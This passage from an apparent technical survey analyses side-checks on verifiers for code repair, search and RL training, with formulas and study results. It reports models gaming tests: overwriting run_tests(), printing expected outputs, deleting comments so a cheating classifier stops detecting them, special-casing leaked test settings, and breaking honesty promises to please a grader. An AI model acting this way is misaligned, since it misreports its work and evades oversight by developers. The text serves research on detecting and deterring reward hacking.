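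*Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) makes the comparison using inferred invariants, without generating tests. Daikon, the inference tool described earlier, infers conditions that hold while the existing tests run. A patch fails if it loses a condition that holds in both the faulty program and the developers' fix, since such a condition probably describes correct behaviour. It also fails if it keeps a condition that holds only in the faulty program, which probably describes the bug. One patch stopped an endless loop by making the function return after its first pass. Daikon then found that the pass counter always rose by exactly 1, whereas in the developers' version it could rise by more.

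If the invariants don't flag a patch, a classifier trained on 671 labelled patches compares the patch's text with the faulty and fixed code. In the final test on 139 patches, the combined method caught 86 of the 109 wrong patches and rejected 3 of the 30 correct ones. The invariants alone caught about half of the wrong patches.

### Eight checks on the same patches

Le-Cong and colleagues also collected results for seven other checks on those 139 patches, which are essentially the ones Xiong and colleagues used. The last column below shows the result of the formula above for each check, assuming 200 of 1,000 solutions are degenerate.

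| Check | Needs the developers' fix | Wrong patches caught (of 109) | Correct patches rejected (of 30) | Degenerate share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tests that compare output values | yes | 16 | 0 | 18% |
| List of suspicious kinds of edit | no | 27 | 1 | 16% |
| Classifier on the patch's text | no | 43 | 0 | 13% |
| Any invariant that differs from the fix | yes | 59 | 7 | 13% |
| Behavioural similarity | no | 62 | 0 | 10% |
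| Classifier on hand-designed code features | no | 70 | 5 | 10% |
| Random tests from the fix | yes | 70 | 5 | 10% |
| Invariants plus classifier | yes | 86 | 3 | 6% |

Behavioural similarity and the random tests leave the same proportion of degenerate solutions among the patches they accept. The random tests catch more degenerate solutions but also reject a sixth of the correct patches, so they leave a smaller pool. There are only 30 correct patches, so each one rejected raises the false-rejection rate by more than 3 percentage points. Le-Cong and colleagues also suspect that some of the perfect scores come from thresholds that researchers had tuned on these same patches.

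Half of the checks need the developers' fix, which someone deciding whether to accept a new solution will not have. A slow trusted program may serve instead. These checks are more useful for auditing training data, where a reference solution often exists.

### Error rates that change with the sample

In *Attention*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested how well the published error rates apply to new patches. Most repair tools stop at the first patch that passes, so earlier collections contained only a few patches per bug. Yang and colleagues used a tool that tries every patch in its search space. It produced 1,988 passing patches, of which they manually labeled only 83 as correct. The study took 580 days of processor time and covered only checks that do not need the developers' fix.

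Behavioural similarity had very different error rates on different samples:

| Sample | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Patches used by Xiong and colleagues | 62 of 110 (56%) | 0 of 29 |
| A later collection from 21 tools | 249 of 641 (39%) | 51 of 237 (22%) |
| New patches that the method could handle | 210 of 493 (43%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Developers' fixes, tested by Xiong and colleagues | | 16 of 194 (8%) |
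| Developers' fixes, tested by Yang and colleagues | | 65 of 175 (37%) |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile, because both groups took the fixes from Defects4J. The number of generated tests may explain the difference. The method uses the largest change on any passing test, and adding tests can raise this maximum but never lower it. Xiong and colleagues used about seven generated tests per patch, while Yang and colleagues drew on a pool of more than 10,000.

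The classifier based on code features did even worse. On the earlier collection, it had caught 95 percent of wrong patches and rejected 27 percent of correct ones. On new patches for the same set of bugs, it caught 82 percent of wrong patches and rejected 32 of the 46 correct ones. It also rejected over 40 percent of the developers' own fixes.

Several other checks were based on the assumption that correct patches change the code less than wrong ones do. This was true of the older patches but not of the new ones. The scores could also depend on trivial choices about how to write a patch. One patch disabled a block of code by changing its condition to "false", which counts as an edit of size 6. Deleting the block has the same effect but counts as 51.

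The simplest check, which rejects a patch that causes a crash or an unexpected error on a generated input, was the steadiest. It caught 10 to 14 percent of the wrong patches in the earlier collection and 12 to 19 percent of the new ones, depending on the test generator. It rejected no correct patches in the earlier collection, but it rejected 14 to 21 percent of developers' fixes, some of which deliberately changed how the program responds to bad input.

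A developer should measure how often a check catches false solutions and rejects correct ones, using solutions from the model or search it will be used on, and measure again when that model changes. Published rates are a poor substitute, even for the same programming language and the same bugs.

### How far the misses overlapped

The repair studies also contain enough detail to compare real overlaps with what independence would predict.

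| Checks | Wrong patches | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite tests and Randoop tests | 381 | 92 | 107 |
| Behavioural similarity and suspicious edits | 110 | 36 | 34 |
| Invariants plus classifier, code features, random tests | 109 | 3 | 2 |

The tools in the first pair, EvoSuite and Randoop, both generate tests from the developers' fix, and their misses overlap more than chance would predict. Adding Randoop's tests to EvoSuite's raised the number of wrong patches caught only from 248 to 274. In the other two rows, the checks examine different things, and their misses look close to independent. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that mixing dissimilar metamorphic relations worked better than picking them at random.

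In the last row, three mediocre-to-good checks together caught 107 of 109 wrong patches. But a filter that rejects every patch that any of them rejects also combines their false rejects. The checks wrongly rejected 3, 5 and 5 of the 30 correct patches, so the filter would reject between 5 and 13, depending on how much those rejects overlap. Applied to the 1,000 solutions above, it would leave about 4 of the 200 degenerate ones, but only between 450 and 670 of the 800 genuine ones.

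These patches also came from tools that had no exposure to the checks. A search that receives the checks' verdicts could concentrate on whatever all of them miss, and their misses would no longer be independent.

### Patches by language models

The old repair tools produced mostly wrong patches, but language models do much better, which changes the balance between wrong patches caught and correct ones rejected. In the 2026 audits by Rajan described earlier, 6.9 percent of the distinct passing patches in one training set were wrong fixes, as were under 1 percent of those by leading models on the DeepSWE benchmark. These are minimum figures, since the audits could count only the faults their extra inputs exposed.

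With so few wrong patches, even an accurate comparison rejects mostly acceptable ones. If the developers of the training set had rejected all 169 patches that differed from the reference fix on a case described in the issue, they would have lost 109 acceptable patches to remove 60 bad ones. The false-reject rate would have been about 13 percent, roughly twice the 7 percent from Ye and colleagues' data. Yet only 6 of the 290 rejections in that older study were mistaken, because more than 60 percent of its patches were wrong.

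The results also depend on which inputs are compared. In Rajan's attacks on SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks with an apparent exploit fell by more than half when the comparison used only inputs that the issue mentions. A check that requires identical behaviour on every input would catch more exploits, but it would also reject legitimate patches for differences in behaviour that nobody had specified.

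DeepSWE is the extreme case, with 12 confirmed wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches. A side-check that rejected 3 percent of correct patches would discard about 40 of them and catch at most 12 confirmed wrong ones.

### A ceiling that more attempts cannot lift

Best-of-many search depends on the same numbers because its success rate levels off at the share of accepted solutions that are correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* measured this limit for several models on short Python exercises. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task on one benchmark and 50 on another. The original tests served as the verifier, and much larger versions of those tests were used to check which programs were correct.

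Weaker models had lower ceilings because more of their passing programs were wrong. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, however many attempts they made. This happens whenever the strong model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than the share of the weak model's passing programs that are correct. Most of the difference came from a minority of tasks with poor tests.

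The picture gets worse if a wrong answer does harm. Suppose that a correct submission is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$, and submitting nothing is worth 0. On a given task, let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and $w$ the chance that it is wrong and accepted. The average value of submitting the first accepted solution within $N$ attempts is

$$V_N = \frac{p-cw}{p+w}\left(1-(1-p-w)^N\right).$$

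The fraction is the average value of an accepted solution, and the bracket is the chance of finding one. On any single task, extra attempts help if $p$ is greater than $cw$ and hurt if it is smaller. When tasks differ, an intermediate number of attempts can be best. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with $p=0.5$ and $w=0.05$, half are hard, with $p=0.01$ and $w=0.02$, and the penalty for a wrong answer is $c=4$. The average value per task is 0.115 with one attempt, 0.149 with two and 0.146 with three. With ten it falls to −0.034, because the easy tasks are finished and nearly all the further submissions come from the hard ones.

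The study found the same shape in real data. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was 5 or fewer for all four models tested, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to attempt the tasks at all. For some models, false accepts rose much more slowly with extra attempts, which the study could not explain.

A side-check raises the ceiling by lowering $w$. In the example, a check that misses 10 percent of wrong solutions and rejects 3 percent of correct ones gives $p=0.0097$ and $w=0.002$ on hard tasks. The share of accepted solutions that are correct rises from 33 to 83 percent, and extra attempts then produce a small gain instead of a loss. But if the check misses every wrong solution to the hard tasks, $w$ stays at 0.02 and the check doesn't help there.

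The argument assumes that the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, so the ceiling does not apply to a proof checker when the formal statement captures the task. It also assumes that the attempts come from a fixed model that learns nothing between attempts, and that the search submits what the verifier accepts without comparing the candidates further. More computing power can still help if a developer uses it to generate new test inputs or compare accepted programs with one another. The study did not determine what happens when a model revises solutions after they pass, or when it deliberately produces more varied ones.

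The ceiling's height is less certain than its existence. The study assumed that its verifier never rejects a correct program, but false rejections would lower the ceiling further. It also assumed that the extended test suites were correct, arguing that any faults they missed would only widen the gap. However, these suites can also reject correct programs. Zhang used one of them with a different model and could confirm only about half of the disputed programs as faulty. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones solve far more of these exercises on the first attempt, which raises their ceiling even if the tests stay the same.

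## Using a check to reject, to penalise or only to watch

Once a developer knows how often a side-check errs, there is still the question of what to do with a solution that it flags. The main options are these:

| Use of the check | What happens to a flagged solution | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final filter | The developer discards it once the search or training is over | The solver had no chance to adapt to the check | The computing spent on it is wasted |
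| Hard rejection during search | It scores zero, and the search builds on other candidates | The search stops improving a false solution | The search may drift towards whatever the check misses |
| Penalty in the reward | Training makes similar answers less likely | It actively discourages gaming | False alarms discourage honest work |
| Dropping it from training | Training ignores it | A false alarm costs only one sample | Nothing discourages the exploit |
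| Measurement only | Nothing, but the developer records the verdict | The solver gets no feedback to adapt to | It prevents nothing by itself |

Rejecting candidates early can stop a search from abandoning a real solution. In SpecBench, a check on a few new programs would have stopped Codex's search from replacing its working compiler with a lookup table. A filter at the end would also have caught the table, but only after the search had stopped working on the compiler.

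Outright rejection makes less sense when the check is weak. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained on their own majority answers with help from a verifier. Only 25 to 39 percent of the answers the verifier approved were correct. Giving approved answers extra votes improved results for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while using the verifier as a hard filter made results worse.

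### When gaming stops paying

Suppose an honest attempt passes the primary verifier with probability $p$ and earns 1 if it does, while a gamed attempt always passes. The side-check flags gamed attempts with probability $c$ and honest ones with probability $r$, and each flag costs $w$. The average rewards are then

$$\text{honest work: } p - wr, \qquad \text{gaming: } 1 - wc,$$

so honest work pays better when

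$$w(c-r) > 1-p.$$

With $p=0.6$, $c=0.5$ and $r=0.05$, the penalty must exceed $0.4/0.45$, or about 0.89. If the check flags honest work as often as gamed work, no penalty is large enough.

Many developers give flagged work a reward of zero. Honest work then has an expected reward of $p(1-r)$, and gaming has an expected reward of $1-c$. In the table, the check stays the same and the difficulty of the task varies.

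| Honest success rate | Honest work, if flagged work earns zero | Gaming, if flagged work earns zero | Penalty needed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 30% | **0.285** | 0.50 | 1.56 |
| 5% | **0.048** | 0.50 | 2.11 |

Under the zero rule, gaming earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on every task that the model solves honestly less than about 53 percent of the time. The check therefore fails first on the hardest tasks, which are also where the models studied by Gui and by Helff and colleagues tried the most shortcuts.

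A very large penalty creates a different problem. If the check never flags an empty answer, an honest attempt beats submitting nothing only when $p > wr$. With a penalty of 2.3, that means $p$ must be above 0.115. Putting the two conditions together, there is a penalty that makes honest work the best choice only if

$$p > \frac{r}{c}.$$

The limit for this check is 10 percent. Below that, any penalty strong enough to deter gaming also makes giving up a better strategy than trying.

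### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A penalty is meant to change which behaviour pays best. Sometimes a developer wants the opposite, an extra reward that speeds up learning without changing the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards have this property. They give every state $s$ of the task a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra

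$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a run from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every run, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent did in between, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form will change the best policy in some environment. They mention a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it earned a reward for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away.

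An agent that edits an interval function could exploit a careless bonus in the same way. If it earns 0.1 whenever its draft starts to satisfy one of the four interval properties, it can keep collecting the bonus by breaking and repairing the same property indefinitely. Subtracting 0.1 each time the agent breaks a property removes this gain (with $\gamma=1$). But the agent still finishes with a larger bonus if its final draft satisfies more properties, so the bonus is neutral only if all of it is subtracted at the end.

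Most side-checks cannot work under that restriction. A genuine solution and solution B, which returns one big interval, both get full marks on the visible tests. A side-check is meant to make B worth less, but a potential-based reward would leave the two equally good. It therefore can't close a loophole in the verifier, though it can guide an agent through a long task.

### How much random error training can absorb

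Training can succeed even when many of its rewards are wrong, provided that the errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the direction of learning then depends on a single number. Let $\tau$ again be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct response and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The number, known as Youden's index, is

$$J = \tau - f.$$

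A perfect verifier has $J=1$ and a coin toss has $J=0$. If $J$ is negative, wrong responses earn more than correct ones.

The index matters because training compares each response with the average of its group. Correct responses earn $\tau$ on average and wrong ones earn $f$, so $J$ is the gap between them. If $u$ is the probability of a wrong response, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, the simplest version of their model gives

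$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,u^2(1-u)^2.$$

Everything on the right except $J$ and the minus sign is positive, so errors become rarer when $J$ is positive and more common when it is negative.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems.

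| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The theory predicts that training with any positive $J$ eventually reaches the same accuracy, and that halving $J$ roughly doubles the number of steps needed. The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, so it confirms that training is slower with a smaller $J$, but not that the final accuracy is the same. The prediction also leaves out the penalty for moving too far from the original model. This penalty is often added to the training objective, and it makes the final accuracy depend on $J$.

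The two rows with $J=0.3$ suggest that false accepts do more damage than false rejects. The formula explains why, at least for a model that is usually wrong. If the verifier accepts only a few of the correct answers and no wrong ones, the rewards vary little and each accepted answer stands out from its group. At the starting accuracy, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 with only false rejects and 0.44 with only false accepts, so learning is more than twice as fast with only false rejects. Near the end of training the order should reverse, because under the same theory errors fall as $1/t^2$ without false rejects and only as $1/t$ with them.

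A developer can also use $J$ to decide whether to add a side-check. If flagged work earns zero, the index becomes

$$J' = \tau(1-r) - f(1-c),$$

which is an improvement only when $fc > \tau r$. Take the earlier check, with $c=0.5$ and $r=0.05$, and a verifier that accepts every correct answer. If it also accepts 20 percent of wrong ones, the check raises $J$ from 0.80 to 0.85. If it accepts only 5 percent of wrong ones, the check lowers $J$ from 0.95 to 0.925, because it throws away more good rewards than bad ones.

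### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

This calculation treats all false accepts alike, but a model can learn to cause systematic errors and not random ones. A systematic error depends on some feature of the response, which the model can learn to produce. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira et al., 2026), random errors delayed training, while systematic errors could also make it level off or collapse, depending on their type.

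Gupta and Joshi report that in these experiments, a model trained on arithmetic problems with a clean verifier solved 85.6 percent on the first attempt. With a verifier that also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model ended at 0.6 percent. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. The drop in accuracy depended on how often the model produced the trigger before training, multiplied by how much extra reward the trigger brought. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. This fits the incentive condition, because such a trigger earns less reward than honest work that succeeds more often.

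Systematic false rejects also changed what the models did. When a checker turned away answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

Occasional use of a perfect verifier helped less than one might hope. Using one on every tenth training step produced a delay instead of the levelling off. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

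The difference between random and systematic errors also helps explain why two experiments described earlier had different results. Zhang's leaky test suites rewarded scattered bugs and left the model's ability almost unchanged. In the train puzzles, the model learned a single trick that was rewarded every time.

A side-check's average detection rate can therefore be misleading. A check might catch 99 percent of the gamed solutions in a test collection but miss every one of a particular type. For that type $c$ is zero, so $w(c-r)$ is never positive and no penalty deters it. Raising the penalty makes that exploit more attractive, because false alarms lower the reward for honest solutions while the exploit is never penalised. The incentive condition has to hold separately for every exploit that the model can learn to repeat.

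### Penalising flagged samples or dropping them

*Steering RL Training* directly compares penalising flagged samples with dropping them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. The prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could define its own version, which would replace the real one. The untrained model used or attempted this exploit in 0.09 percent of its answers. After training without countermeasures, it used the exploit 79 percent of the time.

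The researchers then tried four monitors: a perfect one, the perfect one with some of its verdicts flipped, a probe of the model's internal activations, and a language-model judge. They used each monitor either to penalise flagged answers or to remove them from the training update, which they call screening. They ran every combination three times.

With the perfect monitor, both methods worked, and the models solved slightly more problems than a model trained without the loophole. The penalty kept hacking at about zero. With screening, hacking gradually rose to 0.9 percent, even though screening had removed every successful hack. This happened because some answers solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the tests. Those answers stayed in the training data and received full reward, so the model kept learning to overwrite tests.

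With imperfect monitors, hacking rose above 20 percent in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Screening harmed coding ability slightly less than penalties did. After adjusting for the monitors' accuracy, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised models, with an uncertainty range from 0.3 to 4.3.

Screening can fail when it removes too many answers, because the hacks it misses then make up a larger share of the update. Each update used 256 answers. If the monitor misses 14 hacks and removes nothing, those hacks are about 5 percent of the update. If it removes 200 answers, rightly or wrongly, the same 14 are a quarter of the remaining 56, and most of the others are wrong and earn little reward. In two runs where this happened, hacking took over within a few steps.

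A penalty fails when it is too small. A correct answer earned 3.5 points, 0.5 of them for its format, and a flag cost 3. In one run with a monitor that was right 90 percent of the time, a hack therefore earned an average of

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

while an honest wrong answer earned 0.5, so training favoured the hack over the honest failure. The incentive condition puts the break-even point for this monitor at an honest success rate of 20 percent, if it errs equally often on hacks and honest work. That is about the share of the training problems that the model could solve at the start. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would have brought the average for hacks down to −0.10. By the same condition, any penalty above 3.75 makes hacking unprofitable even on problems that the model never solves.

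The condition does not fully explain this study's results. The judge was right only about half the time during training, yet penalising the answers it flagged protected well against hacking. It caught 85 to 95 percent of the hacks, so its errors were mostly false alarms. Some of these may have been correct answers that also overwrote the tests, since in an earlier trial the judge was much better at detecting any attempt to overwrite them (84 percent) than at detecting successful hacks (67 percent). Penalising such answers discourages the model from overwriting tests. Other false alarms penalised ordinary code, and the model became worse at programming.

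### When the penalty falls on honest work

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence on the size of the penalty in *HACKTRACE*. They trained Qwen3-8B on competition problems whose visible tests it could read but not change. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus $w$ times a monitor's score between 0 and 1. They compared two monitors. The HACKTRACE monitor reads the model's activations while the model writes code. The self-report probe reads them at the end of a prompt containing the model's finished files, the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes".

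The prompt encouraged cheating by stating that printing the expected outputs would count as success. On the same kind of task, a neutral prompt cut the share of shortcuts from 22 to 0.9 percent. The results are therefore better evidence of how penalties work than of how often models cheat.

In one set of runs, the training problems included versions with visible tests that only a wrong answer could pass. The table shows the results on new problems with correct tests, over 120 training steps.

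| Penalty weight | Cheating among passes: HACKTRACE | Cheating among passes: self-report | Honest passes per attempt: HACKTRACE | Honest passes per attempt: self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 53% | 10% | 17% |
| 1 | 30% | 39% | 23% | 21% |
| 10 | 3% | 4% | 27% | 29% |

The incentive condition predicts roughly the weight at which the change should occur. On the impossible problems, $p$ is zero. In the runs with a weight of 0.5, HACKTRACE gave cheating solutions an average score of 0.88 and failed attempts 0.16, so the weight had to exceed $1/0.72$, or about 1.4. The threshold for the self-report probe is about 1.9. Weights of 0.5 and 1 are below both thresholds, and 10 is far above them. The condition can't explain why HACKTRACE did worse than the self-report probe at 0.5, and Jiang and colleagues have no explanation either.

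At a weight of 10, both penalties seemed to have solved the problem after 120 steps. Jiang and colleagues then continued ten pairs of runs, using only problems with correct tests. The two runs in each pair shared a random seed and differed in the monitor.

| Training step | HACKTRACE: honest passes | HACKTRACE: empty files | Self-report: honest passes | Self-report: empty files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
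| 120 | 24.3% | 26% | 18.5% | 41% |
| 240 | 26.7% | 17% | 7.2% | 74% |
| 360 | 21.8% | 21% | 2.2% | 90% |

Under the self-report penalty, most models gradually stopped submitting code. By step 360, seven of the ten had no honest passes. The decline was not always steady, and one model submitted empty files in 75 percent of its attempts at step 120, 13 percent at step 240 and 100 percent by step 360. HACKTRACE did not fully prevent such failures. One of its models submitted almost nothing throughout, and another submitted only empty files at step 120 but later recovered.

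At step 360, no model in either group passed by cheating, but the models had mostly stopped trying to solve the tasks. A developer who watched only the cheating rate would have missed this and seen a perfect result.

The likely cause is the penalty on honest work, which an empty file avoided. Between steps 61 and 120, an honest solution that passed the tests lost an average of 1.99 points under the self-report penalty, twice what it earned for passing. Under HACKTRACE it lost 0.05. The self-report probe rarely gave these honest solutions a high score, with only 2.9 percent above 0.5. But the penalty was ten times the score, so even a score of 0.2 took away 2 points.

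Jiang and colleagues tried penalising only the part of the score above 0.5. Late in training, this raised honest passes from 6.2 to 17.1 percent of attempts, but cheating rose from 0.6 to 5.2 percent of passes. A self-report probe trained on more complete labels did better, with 26.2 percent honest passes and 0.5 percent cheating. The failure therefore came from one badly calibrated probe and a large weight, not from self-report probes in general.

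### Removing gamed examples before training

A developer can also apply a check to the examples that a model learns to imitate before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* tested this on a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model could edit both the puzzle file and the test file, so it could also pass by changing the target or making the test always succeed.

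The researchers collected about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was first trained to imitate the collected solutions, it learned to cheat in more than 96 percent of its answers.

Removing the cheating examples, fewer than 200 in all, kept cheating near zero throughout the later training. The model ended up solving about 78 percent of puzzles, the best result of any method in the study. This cleaning required classifying every example correctly, but only once.

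Penalties during training also reduced cheating. The researchers deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 for a pass obtained by cheating, and all three penalties brought cheating below 20 percent. For a check that makes no mistakes, the incentive condition reduces to $w > 1-p$, so a penalty of 0.25 is enough once the model solves more than 75 percent of the puzzles honestly. A larger penalty starts to work earlier in training. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises that the model had not trained on, increasing the penalty cut hardcoding and similar tricks from 38 to 15 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

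Telling the model not to tamper with the tests reduced cheating even faster, but the share of puzzles it really solved fell to zero under the stricter wording and settled near 40 percent under the milder one.

The penalty was easy to apply here because every cheat required editing a file, and a simple comparison of the files detects such edits without error. Few side-checks are that reliable. Removing cheats from the examples a model imitates does not remove the need for a check during training, since two of the eight models in the study learned to cheat without having imitated any cheating examples.

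### Selecting with a check or training against it

The same check can be more trustworthy when a developer uses it to choose among finished models than when its verdict is part of the reward. Suppose that one training run in five produces a model that cheats, and that a detector flags 90 percent of cheating models and 5 percent of honest ones. The developer keeps the detector out of training, tests the finished model, and starts again with a new random seed if the detector flags it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accepted model cheats is

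$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.02}{0.78} \approx 2.6\%.$$

This takes 1.28 training runs on average.

If the detector's score is part of the reward, a model can lower its penalty by not cheating or by cheating in a way the detector misses. The last two rows below show possible outcomes. In both, the detector now recognises only 10 percent of the remaining cheating models.

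| How the developer used the detector | Models that cheat | Models that the detector flags | Cheating models among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to select | 20% | 22% | 2.6% |
| In training, which mostly removed cheating | 5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| In training, which only hid cheating | 20% | 6% | 19% |

The developer can barely tell the two outcomes of training apart, because the detector flags 5 or 6 percent of models in either case. A pass is also now only weak evidence that a model isn't cheating. In the middle row it lowers the chance of cheating only from 5 to 4.7 percent, compared with a drop from 20 to 2.6 percent in the top row. Training against the detector could still give the better result if it removed nearly all the cheating, but the developer would need other evidence to know that it had.

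Selecting models with the detector does not change its error rates, because it had no influence on how the models developed. This is still true if the developer restarts training after a failure, as long as every run uses the same recipe. If the developer instead adjusts the recipe after each failure until a model passes, this becomes a slow form of training against the detector. Hard rejection during a search has the same effect when new candidates build on earlier survivors, but not when a fixed model generates each candidate independently.

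Jiang and colleagues saw a detector lose its value this way. One penalty they tried used a simple classifier based on the words in the final files. The cheating solutions it was trained on nearly always described the shortcut in a comment. At first it ranked cheating solutions above honest ones 96 percent of the time, where 50 percent would be chance. By step 240 this had fallen to 14 percent. The model was still printing expected outputs but had largely stopped writing comments, and 46 percent of its passing training solutions were cheats. The classifier gave low scores to 339 of 344 such cheats. The HACKTRACE monitor, which was not used in that training, flagged 96 percent of them.

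Some detectors remained accurate when used as penalties. HACKTRACE did so for up to 360 steps, and a classifier that combined several features of the code, including whether expected outputs appeared in it, did so for 240. Deleting comments doesn't hide an expected output, so the model would have had to change the shortcut itself to evade the classifier. A developer with several checks can therefore use some in training and hold back at least one, preferably one that relies on different evidence, to test whether the others still work.

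## How the checks themselves come to be gamed

A new side-check works partly because nothing has yet selected for solutions that pass it. Once a search or training run depends on the check's results, it can produce solutions that pass the check without solving the task. This happens in four ways, each of which leaves different signs in the data.

| Route | What happens | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
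| The check becomes known | Solutions treat the check's own cases specially | The pass rate drops when fresh cases of the same kind replace the old ones |
| The verdicts leak information | Many attempts, each guided by earlier verdicts, close in on a pass | The score on the reused check rises while the score on a check used only once stays flat |
| Shared blind spot | The solver and the check's author make the same mistake | Checks from another source reject solutions that these checks accept |
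| Looking right | Training rewards whatever the check takes for good work | Flags become rarer, but an unused check finds as many faults as before |

### When the solver knows the check

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three frontier models, all since superseded, speed up programs for graphics processors. In each round a model proposed a new version, and the search kept it if it scored better on a few test configurations, such as particular data sizes. Gallego kept one more configuration out of the search to use as a side-check at the end. Of the 53 programs that became faster on the test configurations, 16 were no faster on the unseen one. Most of the 16 contained code tuned to the exact settings the search had measured.

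Three task descriptions had mistakenly disclosed the unseen configuration. One mentioned that the final test would use a hash function called SHAKE128, and the winning program had a separate branch for SHAKE128's parameters. Gallego reran the three tasks with and without the disclosure. Removing it eliminated all four special branches that had depended on it. In one case, the program produced with the disclosure ran at 2.31 times the original's speed on the final test, while the one produced without it ran at 0.68 times the original's speed.

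Keeping a check secret doesn't help if the solver can guess it. In another task, a model wrote special code for a hash width that nobody had mentioned, because there are only a few standard widths. Grids with sides of 192 and 1536 made better checks because the programs had special branches for powers of two, and these sizes aren't powers of two. One task description tried to forbid special-casing by ruling out hard-coded configuration values, but the winning program read the value at run time and branched on it.

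The interval task has the same weakness. If a developer always inserts the distant interval [20,21], the solver can look for it. Picking a new distant interval each time prevents this.

A model may also act on a general idea of what its developers reward, without having seen any particular check. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a late training version of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. One copy was trained on invented documents saying that its grader rewarded finishing the task, and the other on documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty. In a coding task that forced a choice between the two, the first copy broke an explicit promise to be honest 87 percent of the time, and the second 9 percent. For an earlier version of the model the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the model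 had become more sensitive to the grader during training.

### What many attempts give away

Suppose each degenerate variant has a 5 percent chance of passing a check. If a search tries 50 independent variants, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

A second check with the same pass rate and independent misses cuts this to 12 percent, and a third cuts it to 0.6 percent. Small rewordings of one idea aren't independent, so 50 of them may do little better than one.

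This calculation assumes the solver relies only on luck, but a solver that learns from the verdicts can do much better. Suppose a hidden check asks 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether two given intervals overlap. A solver that guesses has about one chance in a million of getting them all right. But if the check reports how many answers were right, the solver can answer "no" to everything, then change one answer at a time and see whether the count rises or falls. Twenty submissions are enough to determine every answer, so the 21st gets full marks even if the solver can't tell whether two intervals overlap.

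*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that ordinary, well-meant analysis can have a similar effect. Its experiment used 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no rule could predict the labels more than half the time. A simulated analyst kept the numbers that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. A classifier that combined 500 of them scored over 63 percent on the held-out records, which were no longer a valid test because the analyst had used them to confirm the patterns.

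### Reusing held-out cases safely

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which answers the analyst's questions so that the analyst never sees the held-out data directly. For each quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy, it does the following:

1. It computes the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise, it returns the training average, which the analyst already knew.
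3. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise makes each answer depend very little on any single held-out case, so the analyst cannot work out individual cases from the answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as few of the questions reveal overfitting. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

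*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions. Participants get a new score only when a submission beats their previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise they see the old score. If the margin for the 20 questions is four answers, changing one answer at a time reveals nothing.

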